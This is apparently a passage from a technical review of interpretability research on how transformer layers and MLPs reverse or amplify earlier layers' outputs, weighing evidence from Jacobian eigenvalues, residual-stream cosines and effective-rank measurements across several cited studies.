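One layer adds a vector $a$ to the stream that the next layer receives. Patrawala and colleagues replaced $a$ in that stream with $(1 + \alpha)\,a$, where $\alpha$ ranged from −1, which removes $a$, to 1, which doubles it. They then measured the cosine between $a$ and the next layer's new output.

The cosine became more negative almost linearly as $\alpha$ increased. At $\alpha = -1$, it was sometimes positive, most strongly in early layers, meaning that the next layer wrote some of the missing vector itself. This resembles self-repair. The experiment shows that the next layer responds to $a$, which the cosines alone could not establish, but it doesn't show that the layer responds specifically to the previous layer's output. A useful control would add a vector of the same length that the previous layer had written on an unrelated token,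 and test whether the next layer opposes that too.

### Which directions does a layer correct?

A layer could oppose all of $a$ equally, or it could reverse some parts and keep others. To find out, Patrawala and colleagues used the derivative matrix $J$ of the next layer's contribution, this time for the whole layer rather than the MLP alone. As before, the local gain along a unit direction $v$ is $1 + v^\top J v$. Replacing $J$ with its symmetrised version

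$$\bar J = \tfrac12\,(J + J^\top)$$

doesn't change the gain, and it provides a set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of $\bar J$. If an eigenvector has eigenvalue $\lambda$, the gain along it is $1 + \lambda$. So the layer cancels a small change completely when $\lambda = -1$, leaves its size alone when $\lambda = 0$, and makes it 50% larger when $\lambda = 0.5$.

For each pair of layers, they took the 50 eigenvectors along which $a$ was largest. Across 50 cases with a correction, the eigenvalues had a large peak near −1 and a smaller one near 0.5, whereas across 50 cases without a correction they had a single peak near 0. A layer that corrects its predecessor therefore seems to cancel changes in some directions and amplify changes in others.

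This is some of the best evidence that layers of language models treat directions differently, but it has several limits. The 50 eigenvectors account for only a little over 15% of the variance of $a$, so most of the previous layer's output lies outside the analysis. The cases with a correction were also chosen for having a negative cosine, so negative eigenvalues among them are not surprising. The peak near 0.5 is more informative, because that selection makes it less likely.

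The peak near −1 doesn't support Patrawala and colleagues' conclusion that the layer reverses features entirely. A gain of zero means that the layer cancels small *changes* in $a$, not that it removes what is already there. For example, the ungated neuron that cut every larger component down to 0.5 has a gain of zero but still leaves a component of 0.5 along the direction. The linear approximation behind the analysis is accurate to about 5% only when $a$ changes by less than a tenth, so we can't use it to work out what would happen to $a$ as a whole.

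The symmetrised matrix also hides redirection. Take

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In both $\bar J$ and $J$, the layer cancels a nudge along the first axis, but in $J$ it also writes twice as much in the negative direction along the second axis. A layer that appears to delete a feature could therefore be turning it into another one.

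### Propose and reject

Patrawala and colleagues call their explanation "propose-and-reject". One layer writes several candidate features, and the next layer, whose attention can gather more context, removes the ones that don't fit. In the number "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the token "202", and the next layer would remove the wrong ones.

They say they have not tested this. If it is right, the layer responds selectively to what is relevant to the text. But the eigenvectors are unlabelled, so nobody knows whether the directions near −1 are irrelevant to the text or those near 0.5 are relevant. One could test this by measuring the gain along the same named direction, such as "million", in texts where it fits and texts where it doesn't.

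One of at least two other possible reasons for the reversal is that a layer might write some information only for the next layer to use, after which it would interfere with later layers. Patrawala and colleagues find this puzzling, because removing the information later would let more layers use it, but it isn't impossible.

Alternatively, layers might write too much because normalisation removes information about the residual stream's length from their inputs, so the next layer has to reverse part of what they wrote. Patrawala and colleagues consider this at best a partial explanation, because the reversal isn't uniform and persists in models that place normalisation differently. OLMo 2 normalises the outputs of its attention and MLP layers instead of their inputs. Gemma 2 normalises both, and its reversal is stronger than Gemma 1's.

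### Do MLPs or attention layers do the reversing?

Patrawala and colleagues also compared attention and MLP outputs separately. The table gives the sign of the average cosine similarity between a later output and a nearby earlier one.

| Later output | Earlier attention output | Earlier MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Positive | Negative |
| MLP | Negative | Negative |

MLPs write against the earlier output of both attention layers and MLPs, including the attention output of their own layer, while attention layers write only against MLPs. Patrawala and colleagues conclude that both correct earlier output but that MLPs do more of the correcting. This is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the cosines. They scaled the inputs and calculated the derivatives of whole layers, so neither experiment isolates the MLP's response. An attention layer could detect that a feature doesn't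 fit and write a signal that causes the MLP to remove it.

MLPs can also support what attention wrote. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes an experiment with 160 pairs of prompts, where the two prompts in each pair called for different answers. Researchers copied the output of one MLP or attention layer at a time between the two prompts. The MLP with the largest effect, in layer 27, moved the model's preference between the answers by 0.131, compared with 0.308 for the strongest attention layer. Three middle-to-late MLP layers consistently moved the preference in the same direction as attention, and the study concludes that they reinforce attention's effect on the answer.

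These results are compatible with the negative cosines. The effect on the answer depends only on the few directions that separate the two answers, so an MLP can push with attention along those directions and against it along many others. These MLPs may also come after the layers where reversal is strongest. The fact that the MLPs and attention push toward the same answer doesn't by itself show amplification, because the MLPs might be responding to other information in the stream.

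### Comparing layers with the whole stream

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the whole residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths word problems. The similarity was near zero at the first layer, mostly positive over the next few layers, and tended to be negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle, it changed sharply to positive, so the second half of the model mostly strengthened what was already in the stream. The other Llama and Qwen models they tested showed a similar pattern.

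They also calculated separate cosines for attention and MLPs, each against the stream it receives. For the MLP, that stream already includes the attention output of the same layer. These separate cosines matter because the phases just described apply to whole layers, whose overlap with the stream is a sum:

$$(c_{\text{attn}} + c_{\text{MLP}}) \cdot h = c_{\text{attn}} \cdot h + c_{\text{MLP}} \cdot h.$$

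If attention contributes −3 and the MLP contributes +1, the layer counts as erasing even though its MLP strengthens the stream. The negative phase is therefore evidence of erasure by MLPs only if the MLP's own cosine is also negative.

The layers' outputs also shrank relative to the stream around the middle, most sharply for attention, before growing again in the last few layers. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half, later layers' outputs changed little, but the model's prediction changed about as much as when they skipped an earlier layer. They infer that layers in the second half work largely independently and mainly refine the prediction for the next token. If so, the positive cosines may come from many layers adding to the same prediction.

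Csordás and colleagues warn that features in superposition overlap, so a negative cosine between a layer's output and the residual stream doesn't necessarily mean that the layer erased a feature. The cosine between the stream at one layer and at the next is often close to 1, which they attribute to the known tendency of transformer activations to point in similar directions. A large component shared by most texts could therefore determine much of the cosine between a layer's output and the stream. A layer that enlarged this component would seem to strengthen existing features without changing anything specific to the text.

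### Does a falling rank show selective amplification?

A different measurement gives attention and MLPs opposite roles. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, studied how the stream vectors of all the tokens in a multiple-choice prompt vary together. After subtracting their mean, he calculated the covariance between every pair of token positions and the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. If $p_i$ is each eigenvalue's share of the total, the effective rank is

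$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Two equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 2, while two that make up 0.9 and 0.1 of the total give 1.38. The covariance between the stream's dimensions has the same nonzero eigenvalues, up to a constant factor, so a low effective rank means that the tokens' vectors differ mainly along a few directions.

In all 14 models that Eliasof tested, the effective rank fell to a minimum partway through, which he calls the bottleneck, and then rose. At the bottleneck in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% on average (95% interval 1.3% to 10.6%), and the MLP lowered it by 6.6% (1.7% to 12.9%). The directions of these effects were the same for both models on all three datasets, although the intervals are wide.

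An MLP layer can lower the effective rank by amplifying some directions or by dampening others, and the directions that end up dominant need not be important. Suppose the tokens vary equally along two directions, so the effective rank is 2. If a layer doubles the standard deviation along one of them, the eigenvalue shares become 0.8 and 0.2, and the rank falls to 1.65. Halving the standard deviation along the other direction gives the same result, whichever direction is relevant to the prompt. A single token whose vector becomes much longer than the others can also lower the rank.

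Eliasof also found that the compression hardly depends on the task. Almost exactly the same layers were compressed when he replaced the instruction to choose an answer with a neutral instruction to inspect the text, and they changed little when he replaced the answer options with placeholders. A falling rank is consistent with the MLP selectively amplifying what the task needs, but it is not evidence for this, and these comparisons do not support it either. They show only where the compression happens, not what the MLP does to any particular direction.

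### Why do enrichment neurons and erasing layers coexist?

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons build features in the earlier layers and that depletion neurons sharpen the prediction in the later ones. Whole layers show almost the opposite pattern. Reversal is strongest in the first two-thirds of the model, and strengthening occurs in the second half. Differences between the models studied can't be the main reason for this mismatch, because the studies cover several of the same families, including Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral and Gemma.

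No published test seems to compare the possible explanations, so the assessment below is inferred from studies done for other purposes.

Attention could explain the conflict if it did most of the erasing while the MLPs enriched. That remains possible for the phases that Csordás and colleagues describe, but it can't fully explain what Patrawala and colleagues found, because the outputs of adjacent MLPs also oppose each other.

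Another possibility is that slightly negative gate readings often reverse the effect of enrichment neurons. Suppose a neuron's input reading is always 1, and its gate reading is 2 on 5% of tokens and −0.5 on the rest. Its average activation is then

$$0.05 \times 1.76 - 0.95 \times 0.19 \approx -0.09,$$

so on average it dampens the direction that its weights seem to amplify. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that negative gate readings are uncommon in most of the neurons they studied, which would limit how much this can explain.

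A few strong depletion neurons could also outweigh many weak enrichment neurons. Enrichment neurons are about nine times as common in OLMo-7B, so the average depletion neuron would have to write about nine times as much against its direction as the average enrichment neuron writes along its own. Part of that difference could come from how often the neurons are active, but nobody has reported how much each type writes in total.

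GPT-2 gives a reason not to rely too heavily on this explanation. Its most frequently active neurons write in the opposite direction to the one they read, but Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic reversal between its adjacent layers, so strong depletion neurons are evidently not enough to produce the pattern.

The best-supported explanation is that the studies measure against different vectors. A neuron's cosine compares its output with its own reading direction, whereas the layer-level cosine compares the sum of all neurons' outputs with what the previous layer wrote. An MLP can amplify older directions while reversing recent ones, as in the example where the layer added $(1, -1)$. The eigenvalues near −1 and 0.5 suggest that a single layer does both. Enrichment neurons might amplify the directions that grow, but nobody has linked the two.

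The derivative matrix provides a way to make that link. Averaged over all directions, the gain of a $d$-dimensional MLP is $1 + \mathrm{tr}(J)/d$, where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}(J)$, is the sum of the eigenvalues. Leaving out the rescaling step, this sum has one term for each gated neuron:

$$\mathrm{tr}(J) = \sum_u \big[\,\mathrm{Swish}(g_u)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot w_{\text{out}}) + \mathrm{Swish}'(g_u)\; i_u\,(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot w_{\text{out}})\,\big]_u,$$

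where $g_u$ and $i_u$ are the neuron's gate and input readings. The inner products are those behind the cosines of Gerstner and Schütze, now weighted by the lengths of the weight vectors and the neuron's state on real text.

Patrawala and colleagues calculated 4,096 eigenvalues, and about 3,000 of them are negative, but that count alone doesn't determine whether the sum of all 4,096 is negative. If 3,000 eigenvalues were −0.1 and the other 1,096 were 0.3, the sum would be about +29. The eigenvalues also describe whole layers, so one would have to repeat the calculation for the MLP alone to isolate its effect.

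Calculating each neuron's term on ordinary text would show whether enrichment neurons raise the average gain, or whether negative gates and a few strong depletion neurons cancel their effect. One could then compare the average gain with the gain along the previous layer's output $a$, which is $1 + a^\top J a / \lVert a \rVert^2$. If the average is above 1 and the gain along $a$ is below 1, the MLP amplifies directions on average but dampens what the previous layer wrote, and the two sets of findings are compatible.
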